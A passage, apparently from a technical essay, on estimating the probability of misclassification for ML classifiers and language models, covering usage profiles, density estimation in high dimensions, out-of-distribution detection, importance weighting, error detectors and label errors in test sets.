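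If the assessor sets aside one of the 10,000 images at random, it belongs to a kind missing from the other 9,999 only if it was the sole image of its kind. The chance of that is 40 in 10,000. The next image from the road has nearly the same chance of belonging to a kind missing from the 10,000. The formula assumes nothing about how many kinds exist or how common they are, but it requires independent inputs. It fails badly on successive video frames, because an unusual sign recorded in fifty frames doesn't count as seen once. The estimate could then be close to zero however many unusual signs remain unseen, unless the assessor counts signs instead of frames.

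The estimate also depends on how the assessor sorts the images. If she uses only three categories, day, night and snow, none will contain exactly one image and the estimate will be zero. If she puts every image in its own category, the estimate will be 100%. The estimate is meaningful only if the categories reflect differences that affect how the classifier performs, and she has to choose those categories herself.

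The Good–Turing estimate also does not show how the classifier performs on the unseen kinds. The classifier may get them all right or all wrong, so if its pmi on the known kinds is 0.66%, the pmi for all images lies between 0.66% and 1.06%. This range would be acceptable for many purposes, but the uncertainty about the unseen kinds would rule out a claim of 1 in 10,000, even if the classifier had made no errors on the known kinds. And the estimate covers only kinds that the existing process already produces at some low rate. If the road authority introduces a new sign next year, this year's images will give no indication of it.

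### What people ask language models to do

A general-purpose language model accepts any text, so a list of input kinds has to begin with types of task. Companies that run chat assistants can measure the share of each type from their own records. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while only 4.2% of messages were about programming. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, found that developing web and mobile applications alone made up over 10% of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. A profile measured on one assistant is therefore a poor substitute for a profile of another. Profiles also go out of date. The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70% in about a year.

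To protect privacy, both studies used language models to sort the conversations. The shares they report therefore include another classifier's errors, which matter most for rare categories. If a model wrongly puts 1% of all other conversations into a category whose true share is 0.5%, that category will appear about three times as large as it is.

A method that combines such shares with test results comes from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They call it HIP-LLM. It divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. The chance of success on the next task is

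p = Σᵢ Wᵢ Σⱼ Ωᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ,

where θᵢⱼ is the chance of success in subdomain j of domain i, Ωᵢⱼ is that subdomain's share of the tasks in its domain, and Wᵢ is the domain's share of all tasks. This is weighting by stratum on two levels, with successes in place of errors.

They tried it on four models, since overtaken by newer ones, using two sets of programming problems and two of reading questions. Having no usage data, they weighted each dataset by its size, which gave 14.9% to coding and 85.1% to reading, and they state that this is no substitute for a real profile. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% and 49% of the problems in the two programming sets and correctly answered 90% and 84% of the questions in the two reading sets. Its plain average is 67%, and its weighted average is 81%.

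The choice of weights matters more when a model's accuracy varies more between types of question. GPT-4o got 91% of the yes/no questions about short passages right, but only 55% of the multiple-choice questions from school reading exams. The table shows the results of applying three of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' weightings to the accuracies they measured.

| Exam questions' share of reading tasks | Success, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Success, GPT-4o |
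|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 87% |
| 52% | 87% | 72% |
| 90% | 85% | 59% |

Their overall figures are harder to accept. Combining the measured accuracies with the weights gives GPT-4o about 68%, but they report between 80% and 87% for all four models and place GPT-4o second. At least one set of figures must be wrong, so the ranking is not very reliable.

Using a measured profile would not be enough to make the result realistic. Lowering the weight of coding from 14.9% to ChatGPT's 4.2% raises the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 81% to 85%, but this assumes that reading questions represent everything else people ask. None of the four datasets contains a request to rewrite an e-mail or plan a diet, so changing their weights can't show how well the model handles such requests, just as reweighting the summer test set couldn't show how well a classifier works in snow.

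### Sets of priors and runs of tasks

Some subdomains have few test results, and HIP-LLM supplements them with evidence from other subdomains in the same domain. It assumes that the success rates in a domain cluster around a common value μ, with a strength ν that acts like a number of extra observations. If a model has succeeded on C of N tasks in a subdomain, its estimated success rate there, for given μ and ν, is (C + μν)/(N + ν). With μ = 0.8 and ν = 50, a model that got 5 of 10 tasks right receives an estimate of 75%, because the 50 extra observations outweigh the 10 real results. If it got 500 of 1,000 right, the estimate is 51%.

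HIP-LLM also learns about μ and ν from the test results, but it needs a prior for them, and experts can seldom justify one exact choice. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore let the assessor give ranges. In their example, she expects a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9 and holds this belief about as firmly as if she had seen 30 to 100 results. The method calculates the answer for many priors within these ranges and reports the highest and lowest results. If we apply the formula above directly to the ranges, 5 successes in 10 tasks give anything from 73% to 86%, and 500 in 1,000 give 51% to 54%. The assessor can tell from the width of the first range that her answer depends mostly on what she believed beforehand. The results can still be wrong if the truth lies outside her ranges, as it probably does for a model that fails half the time.

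The method also gives the probability of completing the next n tasks without a failure. If p is known, this probability is pⁿ. When p is 81%, the chance of ten successes in a row is 12%, and the chance of twenty is about 1.5%. Since p is uncertain, HIP-LLM averages pⁿ over the possible values of p for each prior and again reports a range.

To check the method against a known answer, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulated a system with a true success rate of 58.6%. With 1,900 simulated tests and the correct profile, HIP-LLM gave central estimates between 57.4% and 58.2%, and simpler Bayesian methods came equally close. When the weights were based on dataset size instead, the simplest method's error rose from 0.8 to 1.3 points, but its 90% interval narrowed from 5.8 to 3.7 points. The wrong weights emphasized the subdomains with the most tests, which reduces sampling error whether or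 not people use the system that way, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the profile is right. A second simulation with ten times as many tests provides little evidence, because two of its three central estimates for HIP-LLM lie outside their own 90% intervals, which is impossible.

### Assistants that remember

HIP-LLM assumes that tasks are independent draws from a fixed profile. It justifies this by starting each task in a new session, so nothing carries over between tasks. It excludes long conversations and agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out many steps with tools and a memory.

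Suppose an agent fails on 19% of tasks. If the failures are independent, 12% of ten-task sessions have no failures. Now suppose the agent misreads the project's instructions in 19% of sessions, saves the mistake in its notes and gets all ten tasks wrong, but gets every task right in the other sessions. Its failure rate per task is still 19%, but 81% of its sessions have no failures. It is also possible for fewer than 12% of sessions to have no failures, for example if each success led the agent to attempt something harder. We cannot tell these cases apart from the failure rate per task alone.

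Memory also makes the profile depend on the agent. A classifier's answer on one road sign has little effect on which sign comes next, but an agent that writes a faulty file will later read that file, so its earlier output determines some of its inputs. Two agents given the same jobs will then receive different inputs, and a profile recorded with one doesn't describe the other.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried to measure how much memory matters by asking a model 299 yes/no questions in a single session, during which the stored conversation grew to about 200 kilobytes. They then repeated their calculation with success rates of 94% and 94.5% on these questions, instead of 91.5%, and found that the results shifted smoothly. But the calculation still treats the tasks as independent, so it doesn't show what happens when failures occur together.

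They suggest treating a whole session with the agent as one unit and modelling how the agent's state changes from one session to the next. If the agent's memory is wiped between sessions, independence is more plausible for whole sessions than for single requests. But a thousand tasks in sessions of ten then provide only a hundred tests, and the profile has to describe whole sessions instead of single requests.

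### What rules and standards require

Once it applies, Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will require the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for their intended purpose. Developers will also have to take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which people will use the system. The article gives no figure for how representative the data must be. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, also includes representativeness among the dataset properties that can matter for safety.

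In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, distinguishes between complete and representative datasets. A dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers all the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and representative if its main characteristics are distributed much as they are in actual use. The balanced road-sign set is complete for the three conditions but not representative. A random sample of 300 images from the road is representative, but with about six snow images it barely covers snow. An assessor can estimate a pmi from a complete set if she knows each condition's share of actual use, whereas a representative set has to be large before she can learn much from it about rare conditions.

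EASA also asks developers to define those operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. The domain sets the limits of a profile but not the probabilities within them. If the domain includes snow, the share of snowy images could be 1% or 5%, which would give a pmi of 0.46% or 1.26%. Narrowing the domain can help more than refining the shares. If the car switched the classifier off whenever it snowed, the pmi on the remaining images would be 0.27%, whatever the share of snow. But the car would then need a reliable way to detect snow, which would be another classifier with its own pmi.

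## Estimating input densities in many dimensions

Weighting by named kinds of input can give the wrong pmi if error rates vary within a kind, as they do between light and heavy snow. Splitting the kinds more finely helps, but snow cover, distance, angle, blur and glare all vary continuously, so there are soon too few test images for each kind.

The alternative is to give up named kinds and describe the profile as a density over all possible images. For text, the profile is a probability for each possible string, but the estimation problem is much the same. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 words, and even the largest log contains practically none of them.

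An assessor may need this density if her labelled images are not a random sample from actual use, if she wants to recognise inputs unlike any she has tested, or if her method weights small cells of the input space by their probability, as Dong and colleagues' does.

### Adding up bumps

Kernel density estimation is the standard way to estimate a density without assuming its shape. The assessor puts a small bump of probability on each observed input and adds the bumps together. Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, starts with the simplest bump, a box that reaches a distance h to either side of the observation. With n observations, each box has a height of 1/(2nh), so it contains 1/n of the probability.

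Suppose five images have average brightnesses of 20, 22, 25, 60 and 90, and h is 5. Each box is 10 units wide and 0.02 high. At a brightness of 23, the boxes of the first three images overlap, so the estimated density is 0.06. At 40 there is no box and the estimate is zero. Smooth bumps get rid of the jumps at the edges of the boxes. For inputs that consist of d numbers, the general formula is

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/hᵈ) K(‖x − Xᵢ‖/h),

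where X₁ to Xₙ are the observed inputs, ‖x − Xᵢ‖ is the distance from x to one of them, K is the shape of the bump and h is the bandwidth, which sets its width. Dividing by hᵈ keeps the total probability at 1 whatever the bandwidth.

The bandwidth h affects the estimate far more than the shape of the bump does. A very small h produces spikes on the observed inputs with nothing between them, and a very large h removes all detail. *Density Estimation*, a set of Carnegie Mellon University course notes, demonstrates this with 1,000 draws from a density with five narrow peaks. A bandwidth of 0.05 shows the peaks reasonably well, 0.005 gives a jagged line, and 0.5 smooths the peaks away.

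### What each dimension costs

The estimate has two sources of error. It averages over a neighbourhood of width h, which introduces a bias. If the density is smooth (roughly, if its second derivatives are bounded), the bias grows in proportion to h², so its square grows as h⁴. The estimate also depends on which observations happen to fall in the neighbourhood. Their number is proportional to nhᵈ, which makes the variance proportional to 1/(nhᵈ). Leaving out the constants, the mean squared error is

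h⁴ + 1/(nhᵈ).

A smaller h reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when h is proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)), and the error then falls as n^(−4/(4+d)). In one dimension, the error falls as n^(−0.8), so ten times as many observations reduce it by a factor of 6.3. In ten dimensions, it falls as n^(−0.29), and the same increase reduces it by a factor of less than 2.

To find how many observations in d dimensions match 100 in one dimension, we set n^(−4/(4+d)) equal to 100^(−4/5), which gives n = 100^((4+d)/5). *The curse of dimensionality*, another set of course notes, tabulates this formula up to eight dimensions, and the first column of figures below extends it to ten. The second column comes from a table in Silverman's book, which gives the sample size needed to estimate the density at the centre of a normal distribution with a relative mean squared error below 0.1,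 or a typical error below about 32%.

| Dimensions | Matching 100 points in one dimension, constants ignored | Centre of a normal distribution, typical error 32% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 |
| 2 | 251 | 19 |
| 5 | 3,981 | 768 |
| 8 | 63,096 | 43,700 |
| 10 | 398,107 | 842,000 |

The two figures for ten dimensions are similar only because the columns start from different sample sizes. Between one dimension and ten, the simple formula multiplies the sample by about 4,000 and Silverman's calculation by about 210,000. The formula leaves out constants that also raise the required sample size as dimensions are added. For a normal distribution, 100 points in one dimension give a typical error of about 12% at the centre. Repeating Silverman's calculation for that accuracy in ten dimensions gives nearly two billion points, so the usual figure of 400,000 is far too low for this case.

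A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, for which the simple formula gives a sample size with 1,231 digits. The number is so large because small neighbourhoods in many dimensions are almost always empty. If points are spread evenly over a cube, a smaller cube containing 1% of them spans 1% of each coordinate's range in one dimension, 63% in ten, and 99.85% in 3,072, which is wide enough to include images with nothing in common.

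Carnegie Mellon University's notes show that no estimator can have a faster rate for all densities of this smoothness, and call precise estimation in high dimensions "hopeless". They recommend settling for an approximation. One option is to keep the bandwidth h fixed and estimate a blurred version of the density, for which the error falls with n at a rate that does not depend on the dimension. The blur must still be heavy, because the number of observations required contains a factor of 1/hᵈ. Drawing from the blurred density amounts to picking a real image and adding random noise to every pixel, so a pmi calculated from it is the error rate on noisy images. Another option is to assume that the coordinates are independent, which reduces the problem to d easy ones but is false for neighbouring pixels.

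### Densities from neural networks

The lower limit on the error applies to methods that assume only that the density is smooth. Real images have much more structure than that, and neural networks that generate convincing images must have learned some of it. Several types of generative network also calculate a density for any image, or a close approximation to one. Training adjusts the network to maximize the average log-density of the training images. Such a network could run alongside a classifier as a safeguard and reject any image with a low density, because the classifier was probably trained on too few images like it.

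Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this safeguard can fail badly. Most of their experiments used Glow, a network that turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x) by a reversible calculation. Training makes these lists resemble draws from a standard normal distribution. The density of the image is then

p(x) = p_z(f(x)) · |∂f/∂x|,

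where p_z is the normal density and the last factor measures how much f stretches the space around x.

They trained one copy of Glow on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and tested it on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They trained another on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and tested it on MNIST (handwritten digits). The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher densities.

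| Training images | New images from the same collection | Images from the other collection |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |

Both networks gave higher densities to the kind of images they had not been trained on. A gap of 1.075 bits per dimension over 3,072 dimensions adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the density of a typical house number was higher than that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph by a factor with almost 1,000 digits. The whole distribution of densities had shifted, so the gap was not caused by a few odd images. A safeguard that rejected images with low densities would have rejected the photographs before the house numbers.

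Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect with two other types of network, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, and with Glow trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection. The effect was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. But a network trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower densities than house numbers, as one would expect.

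### Why unfamiliar images score high

Part of the explanation is that images with a high density can still be rare. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, where it is about e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical draw. Yet nearly all draws lie about 55 units from the centre, in a region called the typical set, because the region near the centre has so little volume. A collection of images that clusters tightly around the average training image can therefore have higher densities than the training images themselves. Nalisnick and colleagues' analysis of a simplified Glow is consistent with this explanation. It attributes the difference in density to the means and variances of the two collections and the curvature of the network's log-density.

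This suggests rejecting densities that are too high as well as those that are too low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) does this for batches of images, by checking whether their average log-density is close to the average for the training images. House numbers fail this check if their densities are far too high. But when Glow was trained on celebrity faces, the average for CIFAR-10 photographs was closer to the training average than the average for new faces was, so no threshold could reject the photographs and still accept the faces. PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder showed less overlap on the same images, so the result depends on both the network and the data.

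Networks can also be wrong about images they were never trained on, with almost no effect on the training score. Suppose a network puts 1% of its probability on images that never occur and is otherwise perfect. This raises its score on real images by log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits per image. Divided over 3,072 dimensions, the increase is about 0.000005 bits per dimension, which is lost when scores are rounded. The density the network assigns to the images that never occur can still be very high if the misplaced 1% lies in a small enough volume.

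Even if the network were perfect, the densities would still depend on the coordinates in which a computer stores the image. Suppose the brightness x of a pixel is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If a camera stores y = x² instead, the density of y is 1/(2√y), which is 5 for a dark pixel with x = 0.1 and about 0.56 for a bright one with x = 0.9. The density for the dark pixel is now nine times that for the bright one, although the images and their frequencies are the same. Over thousands of pixels, these factors multiply. Any rule that compares the densities of two different images therefore depends partly on the file format.

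Many recent image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise added to images. Dividing the noise they predict by a known constant and reversing its sign gives the direction in which the log-density rises most steeply. *Geometry over Density* (2026) calls this direction accurate for images like the training data but unreliable for others, because the model never saw such images in training. Diffusion models therefore share older networks' weakness on unfamiliar inputs, where an assessor most needs the density.

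Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that the density of the familiar inputs is the best possible detector of unfamiliar ones if the unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed. But images drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values look like television static, and an assessor is more worried about house numbers or a new type of road sign. The best detector for those compares an image's density among the familiar images with its density among the unfamiliar ones.

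### Why a ratio is often enough

An assessor can often use such a comparison for the pmi too. Suppose her labelled images have density p and she wants the pmi for images with density q. She can write

pmi = ∫ I(x) q(x) dx = ∫ I(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · p(x) dx.

The second form is an average over the images she has. She gives each labelled image an importance weight w = q/p, counts each error as w instead of 1, and divides the total by the number of images. This works only if the right answer for a given input has not changed and the test images cover everything that occurs in use.

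She needs only the ratio of p to q, which avoids several of the problems above. Changing the coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Much of what makes images hard to model, such as the texture of roads and leaves, also cancels if it is the same in both collections. Nalisnick and colleagues reported that house numbers scored 2.389 bits per dimension under the network trained on CIFAR-10 and 2.057 under one trained on house numbers. The ratio of the two densities therefore favours the right collection by about 1,000 bits for a typical house number, although the density from the CIFAR-10 network was badly misleading by itself.

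In the road-sign example, suppose that day, night and snow images each look the same in winter as in the rest of the year, and only their shares change. The ratio then depends only on the condition. It is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 for day images, 0.30/0.18 = 1.67 for night images and 0.10/0.02 = 5 for snow images. Applying these weights turns the usual pmi of 0.66% into the winter figure of 2.36%.

If no such simplification is available, the assessor can train a second classifier to tell whether an image came from the test collection or from use. This doesn't require labels for the road signs. With equal numbers of images from both sources, an image to which the second classifier assigns an 80% probability of coming from use gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The method is least dependable for images that are almost certainly from use. A probability of 99% gives a weight of 99, while 99.9% gives 999,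 and the second classifier would need a great many examples to tell these probabilities apart.

### What the labelled inputs are still worth

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few inputs decide most of the result. Statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size is n if all the weights are equal, and close to 1 if one weight is far larger than the rest combined. For 10,000 road-sign images with the usual mix of conditions, the winter weights give an effective sample size of about 6,900.

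Even this figure overstates the precision when the errors occur where the weights are largest. In winter, most errors are on snow images, and only about 200 of the 10,000 images are of this kind. The weighted estimate of the pmi is uncertain by about 0.32 percentage points, the same as an estimate from a random sample of about 2,200 winter images.

The effective sample size falls quickly when many coordinates each shift slightly. Suppose each test input consists of d independent numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and in use the mean of each number is 0.5 higher. The weight of an input x is w(x) = exp(μ·x − ‖μ‖²/2), where μ is the vector of shifts and ‖μ‖² = 0.25d. Over the test distribution, w averages 1 and w² averages exp(‖μ‖²), so n test inputs have an effective sample size of about n · exp(−0.25d).

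| Dimensions | Effective sample size of 10,000 labelled inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7,788 |
| 5 | 2,865 |
| 10 | 821 |
| 20 | 67 |
| 40 | less than 1 |

A shift of half a standard deviation in each coordinate is small enough that an observer who saw only one coordinate could guess whether an input came from the tests or from use with just 60% accuracy. With 20 coordinates, however, ‖μ‖² is 5, and the 10,000 weighted test inputs are equivalent to about 67 inputs drawn from use. If the classifier made no errors, an unweighted test on 10,000 inputs would support an upper bound on the pmi of 0.03% at 95% confidence, while 67 inputs would support a bound of only about 4.4%. This calculation assumes that the assessor knows the weights exactly, and errors in estimating them would add to the uncertainty.

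The inputs that contribute most to the average of w² lie about 4.5 standard deviations from the test mean in the direction of the shift, and 10,000 draws have only about a 4% chance of including even one that far out. The effective sample size calculated from the observed weights will therefore usually be higher than 67, and she may not notice that the important inputs are missing.

Image data make this worse because the weights correct for every difference between the two sources, even those that do not affect the classifier. If the 3,072 values in a small image were independent and a new camera shifted each by a tenth of a standard deviation, it would take about 22 trillion weighted old images to equal one new one. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the real figure would be different. The shift might not change the classifier's answers, and weighting would then discard good evidence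 unnecessarily.

### Compressing the images first

The usual remedy is to compress each image into a short list of features and estimate the density, or the ratio, for those features. They often come from an inner layer of an image classifier or from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. Compression can remove pixel noise, and it also helps if images occupy only a thin surface in the space of all pixel values. According to Carnegie Mellon University's notes, data on such a surface have no ordinary density. For points on a circle in a plane, for example, the density would be infinite on the circle and zero everywhere else.

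In 2025, it was still unclear whether densities identify unfamiliar images better when they are estimated from features instead of pixels. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model that year on features from ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, to find out. Compressing images into features like these doesn't make kernel density estimation practical. The last inner layer of ResNet-18 has 512 features, for which the simple formula above still gives a required sample size with more than 200 digits. To use kernel density estimation, an assessor has to reduce the input to perhaps five or ten features.

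The weights cannot correct for a shift in anything the compression discards. They give the right pmi only if images with the same features have the same error rate in the tests as in use, just as weighting by named kinds requires for images of the same kind. This condition can fail badly if the features come from the classifier under test. Suppose snow covers part of an "80" sign, and the classifier reads "30" because its inner layer produces the features of a "30". The features then don't distinguish this error from a correct reading of a "30" sign. If partly covered "80" signs become ten times as common in winter, the features will show only a slight increase in "30" signs.

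Features that do not vary with the weather are desirable in a classifier, since a stop sign means the same in sunshine and in snow, but they are poorly suited to measuring how much the weather has changed. Features from a network trained for another purpose avoid part of this problem, but nobody knows whether they capture the input properties that cause the classifier's errors.

Compression can raise the effective sample size by discarding information about the shift, so a higher value does not mean the compression is good. In the 20-dimensional example, an assessor could replace the 20 coordinates with their sum, which keeps all the information about the shift and leaves the effective sample size at 67. If she instead keeps only one coordinate, it rises to 7,788, because the weights now ignore 19 of the 20 shifts. If the classifier's errors depend on the sum, the estimate based on one coordinate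 will look much more precise but be wrong. Checking for this requires labelled images from actual use, and if she collected many of those, she would not need the weights.

### Detectors that predict single errors

A more modest use of feature densities is to warn that the classifier has probably misclassified a particular image. SelfChecker, a program published in 2021, uses the training images to estimate a kernel density for every category at each of several inner layers. For a new image, it finds the category with the highest density at each layer, and raises an alarm if that category differs from the classifier's final answer at most of the selected layers. Because it compares densities at the same point, it needs only their order and not their values, which may be why it can work with so many dimensions.

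Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried to replicate the results of SelfChecker and of DeepInfer, a detector that uses no densities. DeepInfer works backwards through the network from a condition on the output to conditions on the input, and flags an answer as unreliable when the input violates too many of them. For SelfChecker, they used the only classifier its developers had released, a CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 1,955 of 10,000 test images. SelfChecker caught 1,251 of these errors (64%) and raised false alarms on 239 of the 8,045 correct answers (3%). This closely matched the published result for that network.

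If a person dealt with every image that set off an alarm, the error rate on the rest would fall from 19.6% to 8.3%, which is useful for a poor classifier. For the road-sign classifier, with its pmi of 0.66%, the same detection rates would give about 42 correct alarms and 295 false ones in 10,000 images, so seven alarms in eight would be false. The 24 missed errors would leave a pmi of about 0.25% on the remaining images. The assessor would also need labelled images to know that the detection rates applied to this classifier.

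DeepInfer was harder to reproduce. It comes with 29 small networks for tables of data, such as bank and medical records. Pinconschi and colleagues obtained the published numbers for the house-price and diabetes networks but not for the bank and credit ones. They found that some copies of the code were missing a branch and that the program read some results from a file instead of calculating them. In their own comparison, DeepInfer raised no alarm for three of the 29 networks, including one that got 72 of 146 answers wrong.

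Neither program ran on the other's type of data without changes. SelfChecker crashed while estimating densities for tables, and Pinconschi and colleagues fixed this by altering the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together, so that the program could invert it. One would expect a matrix that can't be inverted if the features lie on a thin surface where no ordinary density exists. The repaired program was of little use on some of the networks. For one bank network that got 202 of 1,058 answers wrong, it raised 982 alarms, so at least 780 were false.

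Their ranking of the detectors is less trustworthy than the replication. On the CIFAR-10 network, they report a correlation between alarms and errors, on a scale from −1 to 1, of 0.68 for SelfChecker and 0.62 for DeepInfer. But the counts used to calculate DeepInfer's figure include 4,401 errors, and the network made only 1,955. Many of the rows for tabular data have similar mismatches, so their conclusion that DeepInfer did best on average may not hold.

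SelfChecker was also too slow to keep up with a camera that records ten images a second. On a server with 48 processor cores, it took about 23 minutes to check 10,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 0.14 seconds per image. Pinconschi and colleagues expect detectors of this kind to work mainly on inputs that follow the distribution of the training data. An unfamiliar road sign, for example, could produce ordinary-looking features at every layer, and SelfChecker would then raise no alarm.

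## Deciding whether an answer is right

Counting a classifier's errors requires an oracle, which is a way to tell whether each answer is right. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) argues that many programs don't have a usable one. It calls a program non-testable if it has no oracle or if working out the right answers is too difficult in practice. Its examples include programs that people write because they don't know the answer. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines the oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing, for a given input, correct behaviour from behaviour that may be incorrect.

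Testers of ordinary programs can often check the output against a specification or an older version of the program, or notice an obvious failure such as a crash. A classifier that reads an "80" sign as "30" doesn't crash, and no written rule states which arrangements of pixels make an 80. Guerriero's *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem* (2020) reports that Murphy and colleagues described machine-learning systems as non-testable for this reason.

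In machine learning, labelled examples take the place of the specification. Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, point out that a developer needs these examples to build the classifier, so the right answers exist before the program does. She can check its answers against the labels during training and testing, but the oracle problem arises when the classifier receives an input that nobody has labelled. The problem also affects her tests if some labels are wrong, because a classifier that matches the labels perfectly will reproduce those errors.

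### Costly, wrong and ambiguous labels

A person who needs ten seconds per image can label 3,000 road signs in about eight hours. Experts take much longer to label medical scans and computer programs, so the cost of labelling often limits how small a pmi an assessor can claim. Even expensive labels can be wrong, because experts also get tired and misread things.

Some inputs have no single right answer, for one of two reasons. A photograph may be too blurred to show whether a sign reads 30 or 80, although somebody could drive back and check. Other inputs fit more than one category because the categories overlap. Liem and Panichella searched the thousand categories of ImageNet for overlapping names and found "laptop" and "notebook", "tub" and "bathtub", and "palace" and "castle". Inspecting a building further will not settle whether "palace" or "castle" is the right label.

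Answers in ordinary language raise the same difficulty. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because everything in it is true, and another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. Adding a third reviewer would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about what the chatbot is for.

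For ambiguous inputs, the error rate depends on how the assessor turns opinions into labels. Suppose 70% of radiologists would see a tumour in a certain kind of scan. A classifier that answers "tumour" has an error rate of 0% on these scans if the label is the majority opinion, and 30% if it is the opinion of one radiologist picked at random. Both rules are legitimate, but a pmi means little unless the assessor states which one she used.

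### What wrong labels do to the error rate

In a task with two classes, let e be the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong and r the share of labels that are wrong. The classifier's answer differs from the label when exactly one of them is wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, this happens on a share

e(1 − r) + r(1 − e) = e + r − 2er

of the inputs. With a true error rate of 0.1% and label errors of 1%, the measured error rate is 1.098%, or eleven times too high. Among 10,000 images the assessor counts about 110 errors, of which about 100 are errors in the labels. Under the plan that allows no errors in 3,000 images, even a perfect classifier would have less than one chance in ten trillion of passing.

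If she knew the label error rate r exactly, she could calculate the classifier's true error rate from the measured rate m as e = (m − r)/(1 − 2r). But a small mistake in r makes the result unreliable. If she believes that 0.9% of the labels are wrong, she gets an error rate of 0.2%, which is double the true value. If she believes 1.1%, she gets a negative number. To estimate a label error rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, she would have to compare about 38,000 labels with answers she knew were right.

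It is much faster to recheck only the 110 images on which the classifier and the label disagree. At ten seconds each, this takes less than twenty minutes and leaves her with about ten real errors. However, she will not recheck images on which the classifier and the label are both wrong, because they agree on those. If c is the share of such images, the measured error rate is e + r − 2c. The table shows the effect of c when the classifier and the labels are each wrong on 1% of the images.

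| Images on which both are wrong | Measured error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent errors) | 1.98% |
| 0.5% | 1.00% |
| 1% (always wrong together) | 0% |

The figure in the middle row is right only by luck, because half the classifier's errors go uncounted and an equal number of label errors are counted instead. In the last row, the classifier gets one image in a hundred wrong, but the assessor sees a perfect score.

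The true error rate lies within r of the measured one, however much the classifier's errors overlap with the label errors and however many classes there are. If the assessor measures no errors and knows only that 1% of the labels are wrong, the pmi on her test images could be anything up to 1%. To claim a pmi below 1 in 1,000, she needs labels that are wrong less often than that, or evidence that shared errors are rare. For that evidence, she can have a more careful oracle recheck a random sample of the images on which the classifier and the label agree. By the 3/p rule, she needs about 3,000 rechecks without an error to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these labels are wrong, as many as the original claim required.

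Classifiers and labellers are likely to share errors because the signs that several classifiers misread, such as those half covered in snow, are often hard for people too. A classifier may also have learned a labeller's habits if the same people labelled the training and test images. Some companies make this worse by asking reviewers to approve labels that a model has suggested. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which crowdworkers who saw a model's suggestions chose labels closer to them but worked no faster. The model scored higher when the researchers tested it against these workers' labels.

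### How many labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) made the best-known count of label errors in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which examined ten widely used collections of images, texts and sounds. There were too many examples to recheck by hand, so they trained a model on each collection and picked out the examples where its prediction conflicted most with the label. They showed each of these examples to five crowdworkers, except in the two largest collections, where they used a random sample of them. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

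| Collection | Content | Labels found or estimated to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 categories | 0.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 categories | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | sketches | 10.12% |

The average over all ten collections was 3.3%. Even the digits have too many wrong labels to support a claimed error rate of 1 in 1,000 unless somebody corrects them first. For ImageNet, the workers rejected 2,916 labels, and a majority agreed on the model's suggested replacement for 1,428 of them. The other 1,488 images, about half, have no single agreed answer. The workers thought both labels fitted 597 of these images and neither fitted 293, and they reached no majority on the remaining 598.

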